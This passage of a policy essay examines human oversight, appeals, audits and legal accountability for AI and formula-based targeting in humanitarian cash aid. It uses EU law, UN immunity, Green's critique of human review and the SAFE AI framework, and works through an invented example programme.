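For 2023, UNHCR and WFP initially included 228,300 families in their assistance. WFP reports that the agencies then restored or increased aid for a total of 15,500 families through the grievance process and an expansion of WFP's cash programme. The grievance process therefore helped at most 15,500 families, equal to about 7% of the number initially included. Nobody can tell what share of the errors this corrected without knowing how many families the formula had wrongly left out.

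De Soye and Saghir (2026) argue in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* that the formula's opacity fuels misinformation and mistrust, as well as tension within both Syrian and Lebanese communities. This also harms appeals, because people who believe aid depends on luck or connections have little reason to submit evidence.

The agencies still used a formula in 2026, along with other criteria such as protection risks and whether a family lived in an area badly hit by the recent conflict. But WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) tells families that a standalone grievance process "will not be available" this time. It explains that the cycle is short and that there are far more vulnerable families than the resources can cover. The short cycle is a serious difficulty, since an appeal decided after the cycle ends can't restore that cycle's payments, though the agencies could apply a successful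 appeal to the next cycle. The shortage of money is a weaker reason, because giving a place to the wrong family does the most harm when places are scarce.

The agencies may still correct individual cases in other ways. Vinck and Pham argue that aid organisations should not use AI to determine access to assistance unless people have a meaningful way to appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse the result. A family wrongly left out by a simple formula needs an appeal just as much as one wrongly left out by AI.

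### When a phone or a fingerprint stands in the way

People can also lose aid when no formula has ranked them. Vinck and Pham cite a cash and voucher programme in northeast Nigeria where digital systems deepened exclusion. They seem to be referring to *‘Those with big phones have the upper hand’* (Faith, Roberts and Sesan, 2024), which examined digital tools for delivering aid, not AI that selects recipients. Through interviews and focus groups, the study found that recipients valued the convenience of digital systems, but that political, gender and digital exclusion could compound one another. The most marginalised people then missed both the aid and the information about what they were entitled to. For example, a widow with no phone might depend on a local official to tell her about a payment, and he might tell his supporters first.

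Interviews can't show how many people this affected, but they suggest that an appeals line can exclude the same people as the payment system if both depend on a phone. Women and girls are about two thirds of cash and voucher recipients in northeast Nigeria, yet inequality between men and women makes it difficult to hear their views, according to CALP Network's *Men have the power to say everything, women don’t*. A high share of female recipients therefore doesn't show that women are able to complain. In December 2024, the Institute of Development Studies, which published the Nigerian research, still described digital exclusion as a critical issue in its policy briefing *Intersecting Exclusion in Digital Cash and Voucher Assistance in Nigeria*.

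Biometric systems, which identify people by their fingerprints, eyes or faces, exclude people in another way. Human Rights Watch cites research on India's national system, Aadhaar, which found that people had lost access to public services for two reasons. Sometimes nobody had linked their benefits to their identity number, which is a failed database match. In other cases the system failed to recognise them. Biometric software rejects a new scan if it isn't similar enough to the stored one. This comparison may use machine learning, depending on the system.

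When an Aadhaar scanner rejects a woman collecting her rice, she knows at once and has evidence of her identity with her, but the clerk may have no authority to hand over the rice without a match. An appeals office in the capital is little help to her that day. She needs the clerk to accept another proof of identity, such as a ration card or a neighbour's word, and leave any further checks for later. The World Bank has nevertheless promoted Aadhaar as a model and announced a partnership with India to replicate it in other countries.

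### What appeals reveal about the error rate

In the cash programme, suppose that all 10,000 stops take effect and that appeals are the only way to correct them. If 10% of the wrongly stopped families appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, the agency corrects

1,500 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 90

wrongful stops. The other 1,410 families stay without aid. An appeal rate of 10% is an assumption, but it isn't an especially gloomy one. If only 25% of families knew that they could complain and 81% of those got through, as the Jordanian surveys suggest, the rate couldn't exceed about 20%.

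The agency has found 90 errors among 10,000 stops, so its measured error rate is 0.9%, while the true rate is 15%. If families who no longer qualify appeal as often as those who still do, and staff rightly reject all their appeals, the agency receives 1,000 appeals and rejects 910. A manager might conclude that the model is excellent and that most people who appeal have no case.

With so few appeals, reviewers can't learn from the wrongful stops they accept, and they have less reason to be careful. The self-protective reviewer described earlier had to be 98% sure that a stop was wrong before she overrode it. If appeals meant that the chance a wrongly accepted stop would be traced to her rose from 5% to 50%, that threshold would fall to about 83%. The agency, too, can hardly press its provider to fix a fault it doesn't know about.

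A random audit gives a much better estimate. The agency picks 400 of the 10,000 stops at random and phones or visits each family. It can expect to find about 60 errors. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The agency would therefore estimate that between 11.5% and 18.5% of the stops are wrong, which means 1,150 to 1,850 families. The estimate is this good because every family has the same chance of being in the sample, whether or not it has a phone, an education or the courage to complain.

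The audit is less reliable if staff can't reach everyone. Suppose they reach 320 of the 400 families and find 48 errors. The error rate in the sample is 12% if none of the other 80 families still qualify, but 32% if they have fled and all still qualify. The agency should therefore search hardest for the families that don't answer, and not count their silence as agreement.

An audit can also expose a pattern. The camp where clerks entered the family name first accounts for 600 of the wrongful stops, so about 24 of the 60 errors in the sample should come from there. Once staff notice this, they can restore aid to all 600 families. Appeals might never reveal the problem, because if only 1% of those families appealed, their six appeals would be scattered among hundreds of others.

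### Outreach, advocates and a community veto

The agency could also contact every household it has removed, explain the reason in the household's own language and make it easy to reply. Suppose this raises the share that appeals from 10% to 40%, both among families who still qualify and among those who don't. If each case takes 30 minutes to check, the options compare as follows:

| What the agency does | Staff time | Wrongful stops corrected | Error rate the agency sees |
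|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for appeals | 500 hours | 90 | 0.9% |
| Audits 400 stops at random | 200 hours | 60 | about 15% |
| Contacts all 10,000 households | 2,000 hours | 360 | 3.6% |

Outreach corrects the most errors, but the ten reviewers would need almost six weeks to deal with the replies. Families would spend those weeks without money unless the agency kept paying them until it had answered. Even with outreach, the number of successful appeals would badly understate the error rate, so it makes sense to combine outreach with an audit that measures the rate directly.

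Some families need another person to speak for them. In Jordan, people who struggle with the online form often go to stationery shops, where an employee fills it in for a few dinars. One factory worker helped six other families apply and charged them nothing. An agency could train and pay such people as advocates who bring appeals for others. An advocate who handles 20 cases from one camp may notice that the model has matched all of them with the wrong salary, which no single family could see. But an advocate may demand bribes, favour relatives or gossip about what she learns, so families should be able to choose a different advocate or appeal on their own.

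Audits and appeals mostly test whether the agency has followed its rules, while a community can object to the rules themselves. In Burbaita, a poor village in southern Jordan, people use old cars to fetch water and firewood, and the Takaful formula can count these cars against them. If residents had been able to veto the formula's indicators, they could have removed this one before anyone lost a payment because of it.

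McElhinney argues in *Community-in-the-loop* that participation must go beyond consultation and include influence over "architectural choices, guardrails and red lines". Refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp gave early guidance on SAFE AI, an assurance framework that McElhinney's organisation is helping to develop. Vinck and Pham consider workshops insufficient if outsiders still make the decisions about models and acceptable risks, and they want agencies to define who can refuse particular uses. They also warn against AI systems that infer a community's preferences, because these can appear participatory without giving anyone a chance to disagree.

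A veto would put these ideas into practice, but a panel could misuse it. Village elders might strike out an indicator that gives priority to households headed by women. People who already receive aid might protect a rule that favours them. The panel should therefore include women and people whom the programme has rejected. It is also safer to limit the veto to data sources and rules that the panel considers harmful than to let the panel choose individual recipients. The agency needs a backup method of selecting people, since otherwise a veto could delay everyone's aid.

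None of these measures fully replaces an individual appeal. The audit leaves out 9,600 of the 10,000 households, and a panel that approves a sensible rule about income can't know that the agency has the wrong income for one family.

### Does a successful appeal take aid from someone needier?

If an agency's budget is fixed, restoring aid to one family means denying it to another. People who appeal tend to have phones, some education and an office nearby, while the neediest often don't appeal. Appeals may therefore move aid from the neediest people to those better able to appeal. Takaful had places for fewer than a third of the households that applied, so a family that won its appeal could well have displaced another poor family.

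Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a person must show to win an appeal. In a *correction*, the agency finds that it had a fact wrong and applies its usual rule to the right fact. In a *reallocation*, it makes an exception for someone who asked, without finding that the original decision was wrong. It is a good objection to reallocation, which rewards persistence.

Correction works differently. Suppose a programme can aid 120,000 families, and a mistaken salary record has ranked one family 150,000th. With the right record, that family ranks 40,000th and receives aid, replacing the family ranked 120,000th, which is less needy by the programme's own measure. A still needier family may have been wrongly left out and never appealed, but it wasn't receiving aid before the appeal either, so the appeal has taken nothing from it.

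In the cash programme, the agency might offer the 10,000 freed places to families on a waiting list. Only 8,500 are really free, because the other 1,500 belong to families who still qualify. Some waiting families may be needier than those 1,500. If the agency thinks so, it can compare their needs openly and change its rule. It shouldn't leave the choice to mismatched salary records, which remove families regardless of how poor they are.

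This defence of appeals depends on staff being able to tell justified appeals from unjustified ones. Suppose they restore aid to the 90 families as before but also wrongly accept 5% of the 850 appeals from households that no longer qualify. That adds about 43 households, so roughly a third of the restored places go to the wrong people. If staff wrongly accept 20%, or 170, nearly two thirds do. When an agency gives in to whoever returns to the office most often, appeals reallocate aid instead of correcting mistakes.

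The objection is also right that appeals help people who complain more than people who don't. The agency can reduce this unfairness by using each appeal to find and correct the same error in other cases. If one father shows that a clerk reversed his name, the agency can look for other reversed names and restore aid to 600 families, most of whom never complained.

It also helps to set money aside beforehand, as UNHCR did in Lebanon. The cash programme could hold back 1,500 of the freed places until it has finished the audit and heard the appeals. Some waiting families would get their first payment later, but the agency wouldn't have to take aid away from families that had just begun to receive it. The agency should base the size of the reserve on the audit, because basing it on past appeals would hold back only 90 places, too few even for the 360 families who would win their appeals after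 the outreach.

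## What the law requires and where it does not reach

In the invented cash programme, the agency chooses how long reviewers have, whether families can appeal and whether anyone rehearses a fallback. Law can take away some of these choices. Europe's two sets of rules on human review are data protection law, which already applies, and the EU's AI Act, whose main oversight duties start in December 2027. Both were written mainly for people in Europe, and they offer little to a family elsewhere that depends on a UN agency.

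### Two legal tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based "solely" on automated processing. Losing a food ration would surely count as a significant effect. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

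An operator can avoid Article 22 by putting a person into the process. Guidelines from European data protection authorities rule out the crudest way of doing this, a token gesture, and require that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice closed another gap in the law with its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case,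 a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

The same reasoning could apply to the cash programme. Its reviewers accepted 9,590 of 10,000 recommendations at 126 seconds per file, which would be good evidence that the agency drew strongly on the model.

If a competent reviewer studies a family's file, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the family loses its right under Article 22 to contest it. The family can still ask to see and correct its data. But careful reviewers also miss errors, so the family may need an appeal just as much as if the decision had been solely automated.

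The UK rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also permits many more fully automated decisions than before, provided people can learn of them, contest them and ask for human intervention. In its guidance on AI, written under the earlier law, the UK regulator asks whether reviewers actually check a recommendation, weigh other factors and have the authority to go against it. These questions are useful, but a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most errors.

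Under the AI Act, oversight duties depend on what a system is used for. If the use is on the Act's high-risk list, the provider must make effective oversight possible and the operator must assign suitable people to carry it out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use is on the list. An operator therefore can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, as it sometimes can with Article 22 of the GDPR.

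### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, none of which depends on the provider alone.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the provider can supply | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Test results, known weaknesses, a monitoring screen | Training, tests on its own register, time |
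| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings, a feature for planting errors | Checks on accepted recommendations |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explanations, the source and date of each fact | Staff who know the local context |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that also changes the payment | Permission, and protection from blame |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Separate switches for the model and the payments | A rehearsed fallback |

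For the first ability, the provider of the cash programme's model could list every weakness it knows of and still omit the camp where clerks entered the family name first. Only the agency could discover this problem, by testing the model on the agency's own register.

The second ability is the weakest safeguard, because the Act requires only that people remain aware of automation bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, knowing that an AI was biased didn't lead professionals to correct it.

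A reviewer can also interpret an output correctly without knowing whether it is true. Monitoring for anomalies, part of the first ability, comes closest to checking the facts. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require that reviewers have any evidence besides what the system shows them, even though the experiments on error detection suggest that such evidence helps them most.

A provider can satisfy much of the fourth ability with a button. Whether anyone presses it depends on how the office treats overrides.

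The fifth ability is demanding because the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". That state is hard to call safe if the stop button also halts payments to 90,000 households. A provider that sells the model and the payment platform as a single high-risk system might therefore have to separate them.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so a single reviewer is enough for a decision to stop a family's benefits.

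### What the operator owes

Article 26 requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what a provider can't supply. But the article sets no minimum time per case and leaves operators free to organise their own resources. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to check a file. Until one does, an agency can argue that 126 seconds is a matter of internal organisation.

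Operators must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If the provider holds the logs instead, an agency using the system may have no record to show a family that asks what happened.

An operator that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The article makes no exception for an operator without a fallback. In the cash programme, suspending the system could do more harm than leaving the fault in place. That is a good reason to separate the switches before the duty applies, but not to ignore the duty.

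Operators must tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can also ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The operator must give this explanation even if only the provider knows how the model works. AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. An explanation can help a father prove that the salary wasn't his, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider his case.

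### Which crisis uses are high-risk

Point 5 of the Act's Annex III lists two groups of uses that matter in a crisis. The first covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The second covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or triage emergency patients. According to Recital 58, people who need public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities.

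In the Commission's examples, a system that flags possible fraud in benefit applications is high-risk even if a case handler investigates every flag, because the flag alone can delay or suspend a payment. The cash programme's model would therefore be high-risk if a European public authority ran the programme.

Duplicate checks are harder to classify. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and gives detecting duplicates as an example. The draft illustrates this with exact copies of documents attached to a visa application. Deciding that two sisters are one person is a different kind of task, because one of them can lose her food as a result. Under the draft, the exemptions are also to be read narrowly and do not cover any system that materially influences a decision. A person-level duplicate check probably shouldn't qualify, but the provider makes the first assessment.

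The European Commission classifies software as high-risk if it listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker. That closely describes Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. Software that only transcribes calls isn't high-risk, and neither is general disaster forecasting, unless the system is meant to decide when or where to send emergency services. Similar tools can be classified differently. A wildfire tool that clearly recommends where to station staff is high-risk, while one that provides "preparatory intelligence" for the same decision is exempt if analysts and a commander make the assessment.

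An aid organisation can also legally become the provider. If it takes a general chatbot that wasn't high-risk and uses it to rank benefit applications for a ministry, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. It would then have to ensure that people can oversee a model it didn't build and may be unable to inspect.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has left it to separate guidance to explain what effective oversight requires. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted one by early December.

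### A later start

The duties on these uses were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, which can include medical devices used in emergency care, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the standards, on providers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The amendment also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Operators must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The stricter rule on overseers of high-risk systems remains.

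Systems already in use before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a dispatch system wasn't intended for public authorities, a private ambulance company could install it in November 2027 and keep it outside these rules unless its design changed significantly.

Some operators will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Operators have to describe their arrangements for human oversight and complaints, so an agency could notice that it has no working appeal while it can still change its plans.

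### Aid delivered outside the EU

The Act covers an aid programme abroad only if it applies to the organisation running the programme and the programme's use of AI counts as high-risk.

Under Article 2, the Act applies to operators established or located in the EU, and to operators elsewhere if they use the system's output in the EU. It also covers providers that supply systems on the EU market, but a system that a European company builds only for use in Kenya may never enter that market. The Act exempts international organisations only for certain cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so on paper it could apply to WFP, which has its headquarters in Rome.

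AI used in aid decisions is high-risk under point 5 only if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, provides the aid. The draft guidelines treat state administrations, bodies with special public powers and EU institutions as public authorities. They don't mention UN agencies or address aid delivered outside the EU, and their examples are domestic ones such as unemployment benefits and social housing.

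A private body acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated the work to it, but not if it acts voluntarily. So a charity that distributes cash for the Greek government would be covered, while one that gives refugees in Greece its own donors' money would not, even if both used the same model. Aid that the EU pays for and a UN agency delivers is a harder case. One could argue that the Commission has delegated a public task, but a grant to support someone else's programme isn't obviously a delegation.

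### Immunity from courts

Even where a law covers a UN agency, a national court usually can't enforce it. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN and its assets from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives its immunity. This immunity covers WFP and UNHCR, which are part of the UN system.

Agencies have immunity for good reasons. Without it, a government that wanted to starve a rebel region could ask its own courts to freeze an agency's food stocks, or order the agency to hand over its list of refugees. But immunity also prevents a mother with a well-founded complaint from suing the agency in those courts.

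To compensate for this, the convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes. The cholera outbreak in Haiti suggests that this requirement may do little to help victims. UN peacekeepers brought the disease to the country in 2010, and it killed about 10,000 people. When victims claimed compensation, the UN replied in 2013 that their claims were "not receivable". A US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016, even though the victims argued that it had broken its promise to offer an alternative. The UN apologised later that year and promised support for affected communities, but the victims never got a hearing. Someone whose cash payment is stopped is unlikely to get a hearing when the victims of an outbreak that killed thousands did not.

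Most charities have no such immunity. A family could in principle sue one in the country where it works, if the local courts function and the family can afford a lawyer.

### Contracts and liability

If a claim against the agency is not possible, a claim against the provider may also be limited. Software contracts commonly cap what a provider must pay, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses.

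Suppose each household in the cash programme receives $100 a month, and the 1,284 families whose aid is still wrongly stopped after the review lose three months' payments, a total of $385,200. If the contract limits the provider's liability to a yearly fee of $200,000, it covers about half of that. But the agency can't easily claim even this much, because the families bore the loss, while the agency paid out less than it should have. The families aren't parties to the contract. An agency that wants the provider to share the cost of such errors would have to write that into the contract, for example by making the provider pay into a fund for these households.

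In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people who can't see inside a model to bring claims against its provider. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

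A revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and has some similar rules on evidence. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for lost income alone. A family whose cash aid stopped could claim if a child fell ill from hunger, but not for the missing money.

### Rules that humanitarian bodies write for themselves

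Humanitarian organisations partly fill these gaps with their own rules. The ICRC's 2024 AI policy commits it to using AI in line with humanitarian principles and its data protection rules. Its *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, which many other organisations use, has a chapter on AI and explains how agencies should let people see and correct their data and object to its use. The handbook is written for organisations that may be immune from national law, so its standards don't depend on a court.

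Under these commitments, people can turn to the ICRC's data protection office about data the ICRC itself holds, and then to a control commission that is separate from its operations. Someone whom the ICRC has confused with another person can therefore go to the commission if the office gets it wrong. But the commission has no power over WFP or UNHCR, and following the handbook does not give an organisation such a commission.

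In 2022 the UN system adopted principles for the ethical use of AI, which call for human oversight and for people to be told when AI informs a decision about their benefits. UN agencies' data protection policies also let people ask to see and correct their data. These rules can matter more to a refugee than the AI Act, because they apply in the camp where she lives. But the agency largely judges its own compliance, and she can't take it to court if it ignores the rules. Whether outside assurance can make up for this depends more on institutions than on law.

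### One family's claim

Suppose that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply and that a Sudanese mother in a refugee camp in Kenya receives cash from a UN agency. A German company's model matches her household with someone else's salary and flags the household. A reviewer accepts the flag, and her payments stop.

| Rule | Against whom | Does it give her a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The agency | No court is likely to hear it, because of immunity |
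| GDPR | The company | Possibly, depending on its role |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | The agency | Almost certainly not: she is outside the EU and the agency is immune |
| AI Act, design duties | The company | No claim of her own; at most a complaint to a regulator, if the Act covers the system |
| EU product liability | The company | Only for harm such as illness, and only if EU law governs the case |
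| Kenyan data protection law | The company | Perhaps, but hard to enforce in Germany |
| Contract | The company | No, she isn't a party to it |
| The agency's own rules | The agency | She can ask for a correction but can't sue |

Her best legal route is the GDPR claim against the company. The regulation covers companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they process live elsewhere. But it puts most duties, including those in Article 22, on the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data. A company that only follows the agency's instructions is a *processor*. It must keep the data secure and stay within those instructions. The company may have done both and still produced a wrong flag.

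SCHUFA was a controller because it calculated scores for its own business. The German company might also become one if it used the families' records for its own purposes, such as improving a model it sells to other clients. But to use the SCHUFA argument, she would have to show that the company was a controller when it produced the flag, for instance because it chose for itself which data to use and what counted as suspicious. She could then argue that the flag was itself the automated decision, because the agency drew strongly on it. This extension of the judgment is plausible, but a court might well reject it.

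She would also need to know that the company exists, and to find someone in Germany to act for her. Three months of payments come to $300, less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter. The 600 families from the camp with the reversed names would together have lost $180,000, and the GDPR allows non-profit organisations to represent people. A joint case is therefore more realistic, though somebody would first have to discover that the families have the same problem.

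If she won, the court could order the company to explain the flag, correct her data or pay compensation, but it couldn't order the agency to resume her payments. She would have to take the corrected record back to the agency's complaints desk and hope someone there had the authority to act on it.

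## Oversight by institutions, and when not to use the system

The mother in the Kenyan camp lost her payments because a reviewer accepted a wrong flag, and no court is likely to order the agency to restore them. Before it switched the model on, the agency could have protected her better by testing whether its reviewers would catch wrong flags, and leaving the model off if they didn't. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments should have to produce this kind of evidence before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

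### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the criticism doesn't cover audits or other checks on a whole system.

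According to Green, people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. A government should therefore not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has evidence that the review works. It should publish that evidence and win public approval before it uses the system.

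The section on detecting errors covers much of the evidence that people oversee AI badly. Green adds examples from policing and the courts. London police believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also sees a basic mismatch, in that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check them.

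But some reviewers do better, as Green acknowledges. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the clinicians reading knee scans could check a system's output against other evidence, and they rejected many of its errors. This fits the more hopeful account of Sterz and colleagues, in which oversight works to the extent that reviewers meet the four conditions. If so, a review may fail because one of these conditions was missing, not because people are incapable of oversight.

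The hopeful account doesn't help an agency that hasn't provided these conditions. The reviewers in the cash programme have 126 seconds per file and no facts from outside the register. If the agency says it has fixed this, it still has to show that the reviewers now catch errors, as Green wants. Even unreliable review can be worth keeping, since it spares 216 families in the example. Green proposes that agencies stop presenting reviewers as a sufficient safeguard, not that they remove them.

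Green supports the claim that oversight makes flawed systems look safe with cases such as *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that never changes a sentence has no use.

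Detroit police arrested a man because facial recognition software had matched him with someone else's picture. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These cases show officials using human review to defend a system, but not that they would have rejected the system without it. Adding a human reviewer can free an agency from duties under the GDPR but not under the EU's AI Act, so the protection a reviewer gives the agency also depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

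Green argues that even perfect reviewers could help legitimise an unjust system. A reviewer who corrected every data error in Jordan's Takaful programme would still have had to count the woman with the Egyptian husband as a household of one, and the fund could then have truthfully said that a person had checked her case.

Johann Laux, who developed the distinction between gates and switches with Baum, proposes "institutionalised distrust" as a response to unreliable reviewers. Democracies limit officials' terms, require them to give reasons and let courts review their decisions, because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux would likewise expect some overseers of AI to fail and design institutions to limit the damage. In the cash programme, a second team could re-examine a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and the agency could rotate reviewers between districts.

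Laux and Green both give institutions more responsibility for oversight, and an agency can follow both by testing its review beforehand and distrusting it afterwards. They seem to differ when the evidence is thin. Green assumes oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does, while Laux's distrustful institutions could start using a system and correct it as they go. Green's default is safer where people have little redress, because the mistakes the agency learned from would harm the families.

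### Testing the review before families depend on it

Under Green's proposal, an agency first has to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the system is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions on its own if they need little judgement. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm is used only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

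The cash programme's model is wrong about 15% of the households it flags for removal, so it is hard to call trustworthy when a mistake can leave a family without food. Under Green's approach, the agency might use the model to choose which households to phone, but not to recommend stopping payments for reviewers to approve from their desks.

The agency then needs evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring once the system is in use. In the cash programme, the agency could run the model without acting on its list, so no family would lose a payment during the test. Field staff would first check 400 households at random, as in the audit described earlier, and find about 60 wrongful stops. The reviewers would then judge the same 400 files at their usual speed. If they recognised 12 of the 60,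 their detection rate would be 20%, give or take ten percentage points. That estimate is imprecise but good enough to reject a review meant to catch most errors.

The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to aid. Green's model is a city such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the elected council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A UN agency in a refugee camp has no electorate. The host government may want the refugees to leave, and donor parliaments answer to taxpayers in other countries. A residents' panel with a veto is probably the nearest equivalent. It would have to decide before an emergency, because there would be no time for months of hearings afterwards.

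### How the SAFE AI framework works

The most developed attempt to build such a process for aid is SAFE AI, which CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, published in May 2026 with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK government paid for it. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, sort uses of AI into three tiers:

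| Tier | Typical use | Expected time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that is easy to reverse, such as summaries of notes | 1–2 days | Short impact assessment and short public record |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes targeting or operations, with human oversight | 1–2 weeks | Full assessment and record, technical checks, some community involvement |
| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | The same, plus full community co-design, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists |

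The cash programme could fall into Tier 2, because its reviewers make the final decision, or Tier 3, because the model affects who gets aid. An agency in doubt must choose the higher tier, which here is Tier 3. That is the right result, because otherwise an agency could use the loophole Green describes and lower its tier by adding hurried reviewers.

Before it commits to AI, the agency has to describe its problem without mentioning AI. It might write that 10,000 households on the register may no longer qualify and that staff can't visit them all. It then checks for reasons not to use AI. These include having no clear way for people to challenge a mistake, being unable to say who is accountable, and adopting AI mainly because of urgency, cost or donor expectations. Another is a serious effect on people who can't opt out, as most people who live on aid can't. The agency must pause, redesign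 or stop only if it can't reduce the concerns it finds, and it judges this itself.

The *impact assessment* is a structured discussion of whether AI is suitable and what harm it could do. Agencies hold it once before committing to AI and, for upper-tier systems, again before building or deploying the system. For a Tier 3 system, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* that data protection, safeguarding and community staff should attend, along with the technical team and outside experts. If the affected community can't have real influence over whether the agency builds the system and how it works, the agency should not deploy it.

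A *right-to-audit clause* in the contract lets the agency, or a qualified outsider acting for it, examine the model's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance records. In the cash programme, such an audit might reveal that the matching depends on the order of names. The clause should also let the auditor test the model on records with the names in reverse order.

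For high-risk systems, the contract should also let the agency postpone updates until it has assessed them. In the earlier example, an update reduced the model's errors but left 240 more families wrongly without aid. With this right, the agency could have tested its reviewers on the new version first. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies not to contract with a supplier that refuses such terms. But an agency cannot easily reject the supplier that owns its only payment platform, so they also suggest that organisations negotiate together.

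Before the system goes live, the agency names a senior person with authority to pause, change or end it. The team that built the system cannot approve its deployment. The agency also writes down the minimum performance it will accept, but in the May version it chooses the figures itself. An agency could decide that correcting 14% of wrongful stops is acceptable and then meet its own standard.

All of this goes into the *Transparency Card*, a record of what the system does, its risks and safeguards, who is accountable and how people can challenge a decision. The agency publishes the card before deployment and updates it afterwards. It should be clear enough for a field worker to share with a resident during an ordinary visit. If the responsible manager answered her, a card naming that manager would be more useful to the mother in Kenya than most of her legal rights.

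A heavily used system in the upper tiers needs a formal reassessment at least every three months. A model update, new data, a change of supplier, a more dangerous setting or a complaint should trigger one immediately. The agency then decides whether to keep using the system, adjust its procedures, demand a fix, pause the system or shut it down.

In the cash programme, a family could miss three payments before the first scheduled reassessment. A complaint would bring it forward, but few wrongly removed families complain. McElhinney and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, warning that "absence of incidents is not evidence of safe operation". An agency that heeds this warning would use a random audit to look for errors instead of waiting for a trigger such as a complaint.

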